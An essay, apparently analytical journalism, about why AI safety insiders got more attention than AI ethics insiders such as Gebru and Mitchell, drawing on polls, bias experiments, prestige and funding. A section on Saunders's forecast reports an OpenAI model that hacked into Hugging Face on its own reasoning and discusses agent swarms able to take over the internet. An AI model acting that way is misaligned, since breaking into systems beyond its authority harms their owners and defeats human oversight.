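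Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of papers purely about ethics (2,959) and purely about safety (2,874) at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Silva and Oduro found that safety work grew while the share of ethics work held steady, which does not suggest that one field displaced the other in print. Publication counts give only a partial view of institutions, since invitations from lawmakers and grants could have followed a different pattern.

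However, the two fields are socially distant. Roytburg and Miller traced chains of co-authors and found that five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% in networks of the same shape with randomly shuffled labels. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was 52.9% even with shuffled labels, so most of this reliance on a few authors comes from how scientists generally collaborate. Still, a reporter or Senate aide who starts with contacts in one field is less likely to be referred to someone in the other.

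Mitchell argued in her written testimony that the solutions to present and future dangers are "largely the same". She wanted researchers to change a model's training data under controlled conditions, see how its behaviour changed, and repeat the test as models grew. She admitted in a note that experts disagree about whether a model can do something with no counterpart in its data. If it can, her method would miss some of the dangers Saunders worries about most. But to the extent that she is right, money spent on one problem also helps with the other, and the distraction argument is much weaker.

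### What Americans worried about in 2026

By late 2026 Americans were uneasy about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In an AP-NORC poll, covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was moving too quickly.

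In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from three weeks after Coxon's resignation, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

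Yet other harms from AI worried Americans more than extinction did. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. In August, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that losing jobs to AI was still the leading fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI's effects on politics and the economy ranked above climate change and cyberterrorism in Chapman University's annual survey of fears.

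These rankings do not favour either group of insiders. The public worries most about jobs and misuse, not human extinction or the main topics of the parrots paper. Journalists who gave extinction the most space were not following their readers' priorities, though they may have been choosing stories readers would click on. Polls from 2026 also cannot show what Americans would have thought of Gebru's warnings in 2020, when few had used a language model.

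### How the parrots paper has fared

Safety insiders might also have received more attention because their warnings were better. Later events can show whether the warnings were accurate, but not whether people judged them well at the time. In a post on a programmers' forum titled *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*, a user called thdr shared an article according to which all the warnings in Gebru's paper had proved correct. That is too generous, but most of the paper has held up well.

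The paper's warning about bias has held up, though the crude examples that made it easy to check in 2020 are a weaker guide to present systems. Models still learn from the internet, which Gebru told Democracy Now! in August 2026 "represents hegemonic views". She described even Wikipedia as "overwhelmingly Western and male". The paper described a model that keeps repeating the language of its training data after society has changed how it speaks, and developers now do more to prevent that. The supervisors who reward a model for good answers discourage slurs and insults, but, as Saunders warned the senators, they can reward only what looks right. A model that has learned never to insult anyone may still rank job applicants unfairly, which is harder to notice than an insult.

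The paper's most accurate warning was about undocumented training data. Mitchell wrote in 2024 that the industry had no standard way of measuring what is in its training data. Google had boasted that its PaLM model could translate between Bengali and English without having seen matching sentences in the two languages, and she doubted that anyone knew the data well enough to say so. Harris's example at the hearing, an image generator trained on data that included child sexual abuse images, shows how serious this ignorance can be. In June 2026 Gebru told Scientific American that transparency and proper documentation were still "just not being followed".

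The draft's carbon estimates covered single training runs and were not forecasts, but its general concern about energy use has proved well founded. By 2026 data centres were a national political issue, and the House was preparing a bill on them. Gebru now goes further and says the data centres are not really necessary, which is harder to establish because it depends on whether smaller models could do the same work.

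The paper's claim that a model strings words together without understanding them, and that the reader supplies the meaning, has aged worst. Saunders told the senators about a model that had reached gold-medal standard in a computing contest, where a program passes or fails its tests regardless of how anyone reads it. Two years later an OpenAI model solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. People can still deny that such systems understand anything, if they take understanding to require experience or an intention to communicate. But the comparison to a parrot was a misleading guide to what the systems would be able to do.

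The related warning that fluent text fools people still holds. Mitchell described one form of this at the hearing covered in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, saying that people are more likely to accept a statement because an automated system produced it. More capable models could make this worse, since a reader who has seen a model get hard things right has less reason to check its next answer.

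### Saunders's three years

In September 2024 Saunders told the senators there was at least a one in ten chance that a potentially catastrophic AI system would exist in roughly three years, around September 2027. He was predicting that such a system would exist, not that it would cause a disaster. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he named two routes to catastrophe: AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own, and AI that helps people create new biological weapons.

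The July 2026 incident was a small instance of the first. Gardels wrote in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that an OpenAI model "went rogue by its own reasoning" and hacked into Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. David Krueger, a safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that such incidents are "what we should expect" given how little developers understand their systems. Khlaaf's view that OpenAI had neglected basic precautions is compatible with this, since a company can be careless with a dangerous system. Saunders had accused OpenAI of putting speed ahead of rigorous testing.

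No catastrophe had happened by early December 2026, but it is harder to say whether anyone had built a system that could cause one. Amodei estimated in September that a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet might be 6 to 12 months away. If he is right, it will arrive between March and September 2027, just inside Saunders's deadline.

Even then, an uneventful 2027 would be only weak evidence against Saunders's forecast of 10%. Suppose a sceptic in 2024 had put the chance of a catastrophically dangerous system at 1%. If none appears in time, the sceptic will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and Saunders 90%, a ratio of only 1.1. If one does appear, Saunders will have given it ten times the probability that the sceptic did, which is strong evidence in his favour.

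## Did gender and race make the difference?

Many of Gebru's supporters think that who gave the warnings mattered more than what the warnings were about. In Rolling Stone India, the journalist Lorena O'Neil profiled five women of colour, including Gebru, who had spent years documenting harm from automated systems. She contrasted them with the "powerful men in the industry" who began warning about AI in 2023. Gebru and another of the five, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, had tested face-analysis software and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for white men. Buolamwini recalled that people kept asking why she focused on Black women, although her study covered men and women of many skin tones.

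Meredith Whittaker made the accusation more bluntly. She had organised Google staff against a military contract before leaving in 2019, though she says Google forced her out and the company says she chose to go. In *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, a May 2023 interview in Fast Company Middle East, she said that the people with the earliest and most specific concerns about AI had generally been women, particularly Black women and women of colour. She found it "notable who seems easy to ignore", and summed up the reaction to Hinton's exit as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

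After OpenAI's board removed Altman that November and he returned within days, people on X asked how a Black woman would have fared. Black Enterprise's *‘What If Sam Altman Was A Black Woman’ Debate About Bias* collected some answers. Gebru wrote that the man who had fired her was now talking about empathy for his colleagues, "so we know the answer". Kimberly Bryant, who founded Black Girls Code and was ousted by its board, said that Black women founders "rarely enjoy such overwhelming support".

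Altman is a poor comparison for Gebru. He was a chief executive, Microsoft had offered to hire his staff, and many of them owned shares that would lose value if OpenAI collapsed. Gebru co-led a research team. Bryant is closer to Altman because she had founded and run her organisation, but her employees had no comparable financial stake. Altman was also not warning anyone, so his return is weak evidence about whose warnings people believe.

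These complaints combine several claims that need separate evidence. Listeners may give women less credit than men. They may give Black speakers less credit than white ones, or discount Black women in a way that neither white women nor Black men experience. They may also look down on AI ethics because many women and people of colour work in it, which would hurt a white man in the field too. Mitchell is white, so racial prejudice against her could not have harmed her, but prejudice against women or against her field could have.

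### Retaliation against women who object

The research closest to the dismissals at Google is on employees who report wrongdoing at work. Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, surveyed military and civilian staff at a large US base. According to INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, 3,288 of the 9,900 employees replied, and 37% of those had seen wrongdoing in the past year. Women who reported it described more retaliation than men did. Men with more power in the organisation described less retaliation, but higher rank did not protect women. Women also described worse retaliation when the wrongdoing was serious or affected them directly.

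Much of this resembles the experience of Gebru, a manager who was complaining about her own treatment as well as about a paper. But the survey covered a single base and recorded what employees perceived, which CFO notes is necessarily subjective. The retaliation was also mostly milder than dismissal. The most common form was a poor performance appraisal, which 15% of those who reported retaliation had received.

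Kundro and Rothbard, in *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?*, reached a similar conclusion about power in four studies, one using archival data on 33,715 people. In another, which Rothbard described to Knowledge at Wharton, participants brainstormed with a fictitious teammate called Kevin or Kate, who had either high or average power. The teammate refused to continue because looking up ideas online could lead to plagiarism. The researchers then checked participants' replies for scolding and insults, such as "You are a petulant little child".

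When the teammate objected on purely moral grounds, only Kevin, the man with power, escaped the extra hostility. Hostility fell when the teammate also explained how the task could hurt the group. Kundro and Rothbard attributed the penalty to a perceived lack of self-control, because participants thought a powerful woman who objected was acting on impulse. Female participants retaliated against her as much as male participants did.

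Google's complaints about Gebru fit this pattern. Kacholia cited Gebru's conduct as a manager, and Gebru had written to her colleagues in strongly moral terms. But the experiment isolates gender by having Kevin and Kate use identical words, whereas no man at Google is known to have sent an email like Gebru's, so we can't tell whether the company would have forgiven a man who did. These studies also measure the penalty for objecting, not whether anyone believed the objection.

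### Do audiences believe women and Black experts less?

Experiments with the general public offer little support for a simple bias against women. Sievertsen and Smith (2024), in *Do Female Experts Face an Authority Gap?*, asked 3,027 Americans about ten policy questions. With each question, participants saw a real economist's opinion, photograph and university. The researchers matched every woman's opinion with the same opinion from a man. The women's opinions had about a 20% larger effect on participants than the men's, although the pattern reversed among older people and Republicans. In the later journal version, Sievertsen and Smith reported that the women's advantage disappeared when participants were not shown the economists' titles and universities.

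For *No Gender Bias in Audience Perceptions of Male and Female Experts*, Greve-Poulsen, Larsen and colleagues (2023) had more than 2,000 people in Denmark read news articles that quoted either a man or a woman as an expert. Readers found the men and women equally competent and persuasive. University Post reported that this surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found bias when scientists review each other's research.

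These results suggest that a reader in 2020 would have readily believed a woman with a doctorate and a senior job at Google, but nobody was publicly attacking the experts in these experiments. Google disputed the quality of Gebru's paper and later accused Mitchell of taking confidential files. A prejudiced reader who would accept a woman's unchallenged opinion might still side with her employer in a dispute.

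The results change when race is included. In *Race and gender biases persist in public perceptions of scientists' credibility*, Eom, Molder and colleagues (2025) showed 1,637 Americans a one-minute video in which an actor playing a scientist introduced a short film about gene editing. There were eight actors, two for each combination of race and gender. Participants rated the scientist from 0 to 6.

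| Scientist in the video | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 4.90 | 4.59 |
| Black man | 4.76 | 4.61 |
| White man | 4.37 | 4.11 |
| Black woman | 2.99 | 2.78 |

White women and Black men both scored higher than white men, so being a woman or being Black did not by itself lower a scientist's rating. Black women scored 1.38 points below white men for competence. Their average rating was lowest when the film was about a white girl, at 2.29, compared with 3.68 when it was about a Black boy. The participants' own race, gender, education and party did not change these patterns.

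The size of that gap is uncertain. Only two actors played the Black women, so something about their delivery could have affected the scores. The published averages are also hard to reconcile. The average competence rating was about 4.8 across the whole sample, but the four groups in the table average about 4.3. Eom and colleagues assigned participants at random, so unequal group sizes probably don't explain the difference.

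If a penalty of this kind exists, it would have affected Gebru and spared Mitchell. They shared an employer, a team and a disputed paper, so comparing them is the closest the main cases come to a test of race. Gebru got much more attention than Mitchell, which is the opposite of what we would expect from such a penalty. The comparison looks different on personal harm, since Gebru told O'Neil that she spent months hiring lawyers and fending off stalkers, and lost weight from the stress. Mitchell also testified to the Senate, while Gebru has no known invitation to do so. These differences don't settle whether race mattered, because Google dismissed Gebru first, which made Mitchell's firing look like a follow-up, and greater fame attracts more abuse.

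The audience may also matter. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Racial Representation Impacts African Americans' Trust in Scientific Institutions* (2025) describes a survey in which Black Americans said they would trust Black scientists more than other scientists. That would put Gebru at a disadvantage with mostly white editors and lawmakers. Eom and colleagues found no such difference between Black and white participants, perhaps because they measured reactions to a particular person instead of asking people whom they would trust.

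Scientists may judge a woman more harshly than the public does. Armstrong and Adamson (2021), in *The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists’ media statements*, asked British environmental scientists to rate a statement that mixed science with advocacy. When the statement carried a woman's name, male scientists rated her as more "dramatic" and "biased" than female scientists did. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of the academics who dismissed Gebru's work as "advocacy". It suggests that some of them might have been kinder to a man who wrote the same thing, but it cannot show that any would have been.

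Other traits can outweigh both gender and race. *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) describes a March 2020 experiment in which 1,005 American adults chose between imaginary scientific advisers who differed in sex, race, field, employer and political party. Party and professional background stood out as influences on their choices.

### Who gets quoted about AI

Reporters quote men about AI far more often than they quote women. *Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism* reports an analysis by the consultancy AKAS of 5 million online news articles from 2023 that mentioned AI. The press quoted five men (Musk, Altman, Hinton, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI) eight times as often as all 42 women on Time's list of 100 influential people in AI, or about 67 times as often per person. Gebru and Mitchell were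 both on that list.

That number overstates the effect of gender, because four of the five men ran large companies and almost any researcher is much less famous than Musk. A fairer test would compare the 42 women with the less famous men on the same list.

*¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026) avoided this problem by counting everyone quoted in 311 articles about AI in the Spanish newspapers El País and El Mundo in the first half of 2025. Women made up 26.8% of the 529 sources. Sonmez and colleagues cite a similar figure, 27%, for women's share of American scientists in computing and mathematics in 2018, so the newspapers may largely have reproduced an imbalance in the profession. Women's share fell to 18.9% in technology stories but was slightly above the overall figure, at 29.6%, in articles focused on threats and risks. The count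 does not separate the risk of discrimination from the risk of extinction.

In December 2023, The New York Times published a list of twelve people behind modern AI that included no women, as VentureBeat's *Fei-Fei Li and the binders full of women in AI* complained. The list left out Li, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist at Google. She is known for technical research, so the newspaper cannot have omitted her for lack of interest in AI ethics. This is only one list, but it suggests that a woman could be overlooked for reasons other than the subject she works on.

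### Women who warned about safety

If gender decided how insiders fared, women who warned about safety should have done about as badly as Gebru and Mitchell, and men who raised ethical or unusual concerns at Google should have done clearly better. The table shows what this would predict for each comparison case.

| Insider | What happened | What to expect if gender were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Left OpenAI's board in November 2023 after voting to remove Altman | Less standing than men who voted the same way |
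| Gretchen Krueger | Resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 | Less attention than men who left that week, even allowing for rank |
| Rosie Campbell | Left OpenAI in November 2024 | Less attention than the man who had led her team, even allowing for rank |
| Ryan Beiermeister | Fired by OpenAI, as reported in February 2026 | Harsher treatment than a man who made the same objection |
| Samy Bengio | Resigned from Google in April 2021 | A lower personal cost than Gebru and Mitchell paid |
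| El Mahdi El Mhamdi | Resigned from Google in 2023 | A better hearing than Gebru got for a similar complaint |
| Blake Lemoine | Fired by Google in July 2022 | More belief than a woman would get for the same claim |

Toner and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, voted with Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, to remove Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid but gave no examples. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. When Altman returned, both women lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his and two more men joined him. Gender may not explain who stayed, because Sutskever also lost his seat, even though he had publicly regretted his vote, and D'Angelo had helped negotiate Altman's return.

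In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine that an outside review had found Altman's removal was not about product safety. Toner still appeared before the Senate that September, where senators asked her about more subjects than they asked either man on the panel. McCauley has been much less prominent, and since both are women, gender cannot explain that difference.

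Krueger worked on policy at OpenAI and said she resigned a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She wrote on X that she shared their concerns and had others, including AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. She warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. Her posts got far less coverage than Leike's. Gender may have contributed, but Leike was much more senior, and some of Krueger's concerns came from AI ethics.

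Campbell's case has the same weakness. She was on the team of Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on readiness for AGI. She left six weeks after he did and wrote that changes at the company over the past year had unsettled her. Brundage's departure made more news, as one would expect, since he was her manager and they left for similar reasons.

CNN, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI fired Beiermeister after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence behind the complaint. Her dismissal fits Kundro and Rothbard's finding that seniority protects women poorly, but OpenAI had also fired Aschenbrenner,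 a man, over alleged leaking.

In the same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising. She feared that ChatGPT could manipulate people who had confided in it about their health and relationships. The New York Times published her essay about this, so by 2026 being a woman and warning about something other than extinction did not prevent her from reaching a large audience, though she was writing about a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

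### Men who objected at Google

Bengio's case fits the gender explanation best. He lost some responsibilities after siding with Gebru, but nobody accused him of misconduct. He was also more senior than either woman and chose to resign. Because he gave no public warning about language models, his case shows only the consequences he faced for taking her side.

El Mhamdi is a much better match for Gebru, and his case points the other way. He worked part-time at Google while teaching at a French university, and in 2022 he wrote a paper arguing mathematically that very large models are especially vulnerable to attack and put private data at risk. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Google's reviewers had demanded substantial changes. El Mhamdi refused, released the paper through his university and later resigned, complaining of "research censorship". His case got a few paragraphs in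 a longer article. No petition with thousands of signatures followed, and no members of Congress are known to have written to Google about him.

El Mhamdi, a man who made a very similar complaint about the same company, got much less attention than Gebru, probably mainly because he was less well known, worked in Europe and had not been fired. Still, being a man did not get him a good hearing. He is Moroccan, so his case cannot show how a white man would have fared.

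Lemoine, who is white, got worldwide attention in June 2022 when he told The Washington Post that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was sentient. Few researchers believed him. Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for breaking its employment and data security policies, grounds much like those it had given for firing Mitchell. The Post quoted Mitchell as an expert who disagreed with him. It then published an article in which she and Gebru pointed out that they had warned Google about people mistaking fluent text for a mind. The Post had once covered both women as dismissed employees, but in this dispute it treated them as authorities on a man's claim.

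These cases rule out gender as the decisive cause. Toner gained standing, as had Frances Haugen, whose disclosures about Facebook led to her Senate testimony in October 2021, while Lemoine was not believed and El Mhamdi attracted little attention. Gender could still have had a smaller effect, since each case also differs from the others in rank, timing or evidence. The cases provide even less evidence about the specific penalty Eom and colleagues measured, because none of the best-known people who left OpenAI or Anthropic over safety is a Black woman.

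### When the subject depends on the speaker

The main difficulty with the gender and race explanation is that people's backgrounds influence what they warn about. Rumman Chowdhury, who led an ethics team at Twitter, told O'Neil that people who fear an AI catastrophe are often rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality. She thinks this is why they can see the biggest problem as whether AI might "set off a nuclear weapon". Gebru became worried about AI after noticing almost no Black people at AI conferences. If Chowdhury is right, a reporter who prefers stories about extinction will quote more white men, even without doubting any woman's word.

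One reply is that people may value a subject less because of who studies it. For *Objectivity interrogation of racial scholarship in psychology and management* (2024), Torrez, Dupree and Kraus interviewed researchers who study race. Of the scholars of colour, 87% described at least one time when someone questioned their objectivity. One recalled white professors dismissing colleagues who worked on diversity as "all those people studying their own issues". Buolamwini's questioners and the academics who called Gebru's work "identity politics" seem to have had a similar suspicion.

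Torrez and colleagues relied on the scholars' own accounts, from fields far from computing, so they cannot show how AI ethics would have been received if white men had founded it. But their findings make the reply plausible, and the reply changes how some of the comparison cases should be interpreted. If prejudice has already lowered the status of research on discrimination, a white man who takes up the subject will also get a poor hearing. His experience will seem to prove that race and gender don't matter, even though prejudice caused it.

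This reply can also make the theory almost impossible to disprove, because it counts a woman's poor reception as prejudice against her and a man's as prejudice against her field. An experiment could separate the two by giving participants the same warning about biased software under different names and varying what they are told about who usually works on the subject. A lower rating under a woman's name would suggest prejudice against the speaker. If every speaker's rating fell when participants were told that mostly women or Black researchers study the subject, that would suggest prejudice against the field.

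## Did prestige and powerful backers make the difference?

Whittaker complained that people believed Hinton because they were "hearing it from the father", and she could have meant his rank as easily as his gender. An insider can get prestige from a famous employer, from their own work, or from eminent people who vouch for them.

The employer's fame explains little of the difference. Google in 2020 was at least as eminent as OpenAI in 2024. Insiders from the same company also fared very differently, as Hinton, Gebru and El Mhamdi did at Google. Sharma and Coxon left Anthropic seven months apart, and Coxon's posts got about a hundred times as many views.

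Studies give mixed results on whether an author's institution affects how other scientists judge the work. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts from high-status and lower-status universities. The university made little difference to the ratings. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations favoured famous authors, top universities and top companies. Even a strong preference for top companies would have helped people from both Google and OpenAI.

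### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton had more personal prestige than any other insider in this comparison. In 2012 he and two graduate students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, built neural networks that recognised objects in images far better than earlier systems. Their start-up had no products, yet Google paid $44 million for it after an auction that also drew Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, according to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out*. He then split his time equally between Google, where he became a vice president, and the University of Toronto.

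The New York Times broke the news on 1 May 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He said he left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he was worried about fake text and images, and that he called Google a "proper steward" of the technology. He also no longer believed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

The next day Hinton was on the front page of the Times and on CNN. Korn, in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, reported that Hinton had no solution to offer and had not signed a recent petition for a pause in AI development, because China would carry on anyway. By 4 May, both Musk and the White House had asked for his advice, Royle (2023) reported in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*. His timing was good, because White House officials were already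 meeting the heads of AI companies that week, but the White House rarely contacts people within days of their quitting a job.

Hinton had disclosed nothing about Google. A column for the engineering institution IET pointed out that this was "not a Timnit Gebru/Margaret Mitchell re-run", since he was not attacking his employer. An opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2023) complained that his exit looked "nothing like whistle-blowing" and that he should reveal what went on inside the company, as Gebru had. Gebru told Fortune (2022) that her paper would probably not have attracted much attention if Google had not fired her. Hinton, by contrast, could make front-page news by leaving on good terms and giving his opinion.

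Some of this deference was reasonable. Hinton had helped to develop the methods these systems use to learn, and an AI newsletter, in *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, called his thoughts on AI risk "exceptionally well informed". But his standing did not make his forecasts reliable. Anyone who had deferred to him a few years earlier would have concluded that the danger was decades away. Other experts also disagreed with him, including Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models and ran a company in which Hinton had invested. Gomez told O'Brien that fears of an extinction-level event were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do.

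### "Existentially serious"

On CNN, Jake Tapper asked Hinton about Gebru's dismissal, which Hinton had not commented on publicly when it happened. Hinton answered that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over, Rolling Stone India reported. If "existential" refers to human extinction, this is true almost by definition, since nobody expects biased software to cause it. But his answer did not explain his silence, because Google could have treated Gebru unfairly whether or not her subject was the most important one in AI.

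Whittaker objected to Hinton's ranking of AI's dangers and to his earlier silence. She told Fast Company Middle East that discrimination is existential for the people it harms. She called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not shown up when Gebru and Mitchell took risks much earlier in their careers. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if they are safe, so a senior colleague who stays quiet while others lose their jobs tacitly endorses the punishment. In a tweet quoted by Thalen in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, she accepted that AI poses risks but said she was "ceaselessly annoyed by the pattern". The headline overstated Hinton's role at Google, where Jeff Dean was the head of AI.

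Mitchell made the same complaint about his silence that week. He was skipping over present harms, she told O'Brien, including hate speech and non-consensual pornography.

In *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner*, Olson argued that Geoffrey Hinton would have done more good by speaking up years earlier, alongside researchers who could not fall back on retirement. In 2015 Hinton had already discussed with another researcher how politicians might use AI to terrorise people. When someone asked why he carried on, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

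Friends attributed Hinton's silence to loyalty. According to The Irish Times, he never aired grievances about an employer in public, on principle. In 2018, over 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work for the US military, as part of a protest Whittaker helped to organise. Hinton did not sign. He spoke privately to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said he was a bit upset about the work too. As far as is known, Gebru and Mitchell had no comparable access. Someone who can object directly to a founder has less need to sign a petition, and may not notice how much other people depend on petitions.

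Hinton gave a fuller reply to Rolling Stone that August. He said he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He stood by his ranking of the dangers but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

This is a fair reason not to take sides on who was right. It also shows how an insider can lose out because of a network she does not belong to. Hinton relied on people he already trusted, and some of them evidently doubted Gebru's side of the story. But his habit of loyalty suggests he might have said nothing in public even if all of them had believed her.

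### The same paper under two names

Hinton's case cannot show how much his name added to his credibility, because nobody else gave the same interviews. Experimenters can better estimate the effect of a name by changing only the name on a piece of work.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper with two real authors. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the employer's prestige did not vary. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison the invitation named no author, so that fame could not influence who agreed to take part. The manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name at all. These 313 reviewers made the following recommendations:

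| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Accept, or accept after minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Smith's name helped the paper more than Inoua's name hurt it. Compared with the anonymous version, the rejection rate was about 26 percentage points lower when reviewers saw the laureate's name and about 17 points higher when they saw the novice's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although all the reviewers had the same data. A laureate's record is some evidence of quality, but these reviewers had the whole paper and did not need to rely so heavily on the author's record.

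The experiment used only one paper and one pair of names, and the names may have suggested differences in ethnic background as well as rank. Huber and colleagues also found that the penalty for Inoua shrank when the invitation named him, because the reviewers who then accepted were more lenient. People who choose to read an obscure researcher's work may therefore judge it fairly, though everyone else may judge it harshly.

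Newcomers seem to face a similar problem in computer science. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading conferences and found that people new to a conference published less where reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences could differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Rank can therefore explain much of the difference between Hinton's reception and Gebru's, but much less of why the people who left OpenAI fared better. Fortune (2020) described Gebru as well known among machine learning researchers for her work on bias. She and Mitchell had co-led a team at Google, as Leike had at OpenAI. Saunders and Kokotajlo were less senior than all three, but Saunders testified to the Senate within seven months of resigning.

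### Who vouched for them

Insiders without much prestige can gain some from famous supporters, as the signatories of the "right to warn" letter did when Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. Gebru had far more supporters, about 6,900 by MIT Technology Review's count of the petition. Some were eminent too. Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) quoted the chair of the British government's AI Council supporting her. But a reporter can name all three of the letter's famous endorsers in one sentence, and can only describe a group of 6,900 by its size.

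The famous researchers were not independent of each other. Bengio is Hinton's friend and long-time collaborator, and Sutskever was Hinton's student. Agreement among friends who have discussed a question for years is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

Hinton's endorsement became more valuable in October 2024, when he shared the Nobel Prize in physics. Bennett and Cuevas's 2023 report on his exit now carries an editor's note about the prize. Hetzner (2024) reported in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud* that Hinton was proud that one of his students had fired Altman. The prize put the boardroom dispute back in the news, but by then Altman had been running OpenAI again for almost eleven months. Gebru has also won an award, for which Democracy Now! called her an "Alternative Nobel" winner in a headline.

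### Who paid for the experts

Safety insiders who went to Washington found people there who already knew their arguments. In the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The grantmaker is close to effective altruism and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed the fellows. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress.

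| Organisation | Money from Open Philanthropy | Reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | It has no particular policy goals, does not select fellows for their views on long-term risk and does not steer them to particular offices |
| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021 | It has complete discretion over its research, and some of its staff stress present harms |
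| RAND, a think tank | $5.5 million for AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 | Its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings |

Open Philanthropy also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton, Altman and Amodei signed in May 2023. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that it funded many people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that it had played no active role in choosing or placing Horizon's fellows. In a document it last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

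Horizon kept growing. Another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an appeal to donors, reported that every fellow who finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

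Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that lawmakers would give AI only "one shot" before moving on, and that this network would use it on distant dangers. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But those ties would be a poor reason to help Saunders or Coxon, who were attacking the same two companies.

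The network reached lawmakers. Jeff Alstott of RAND sent a proposal for AI licences to some 40 congressional staff members in 2023 and testified that September about existential risk. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney apparently believed the warning months before Leike or Saunders left OpenAI.

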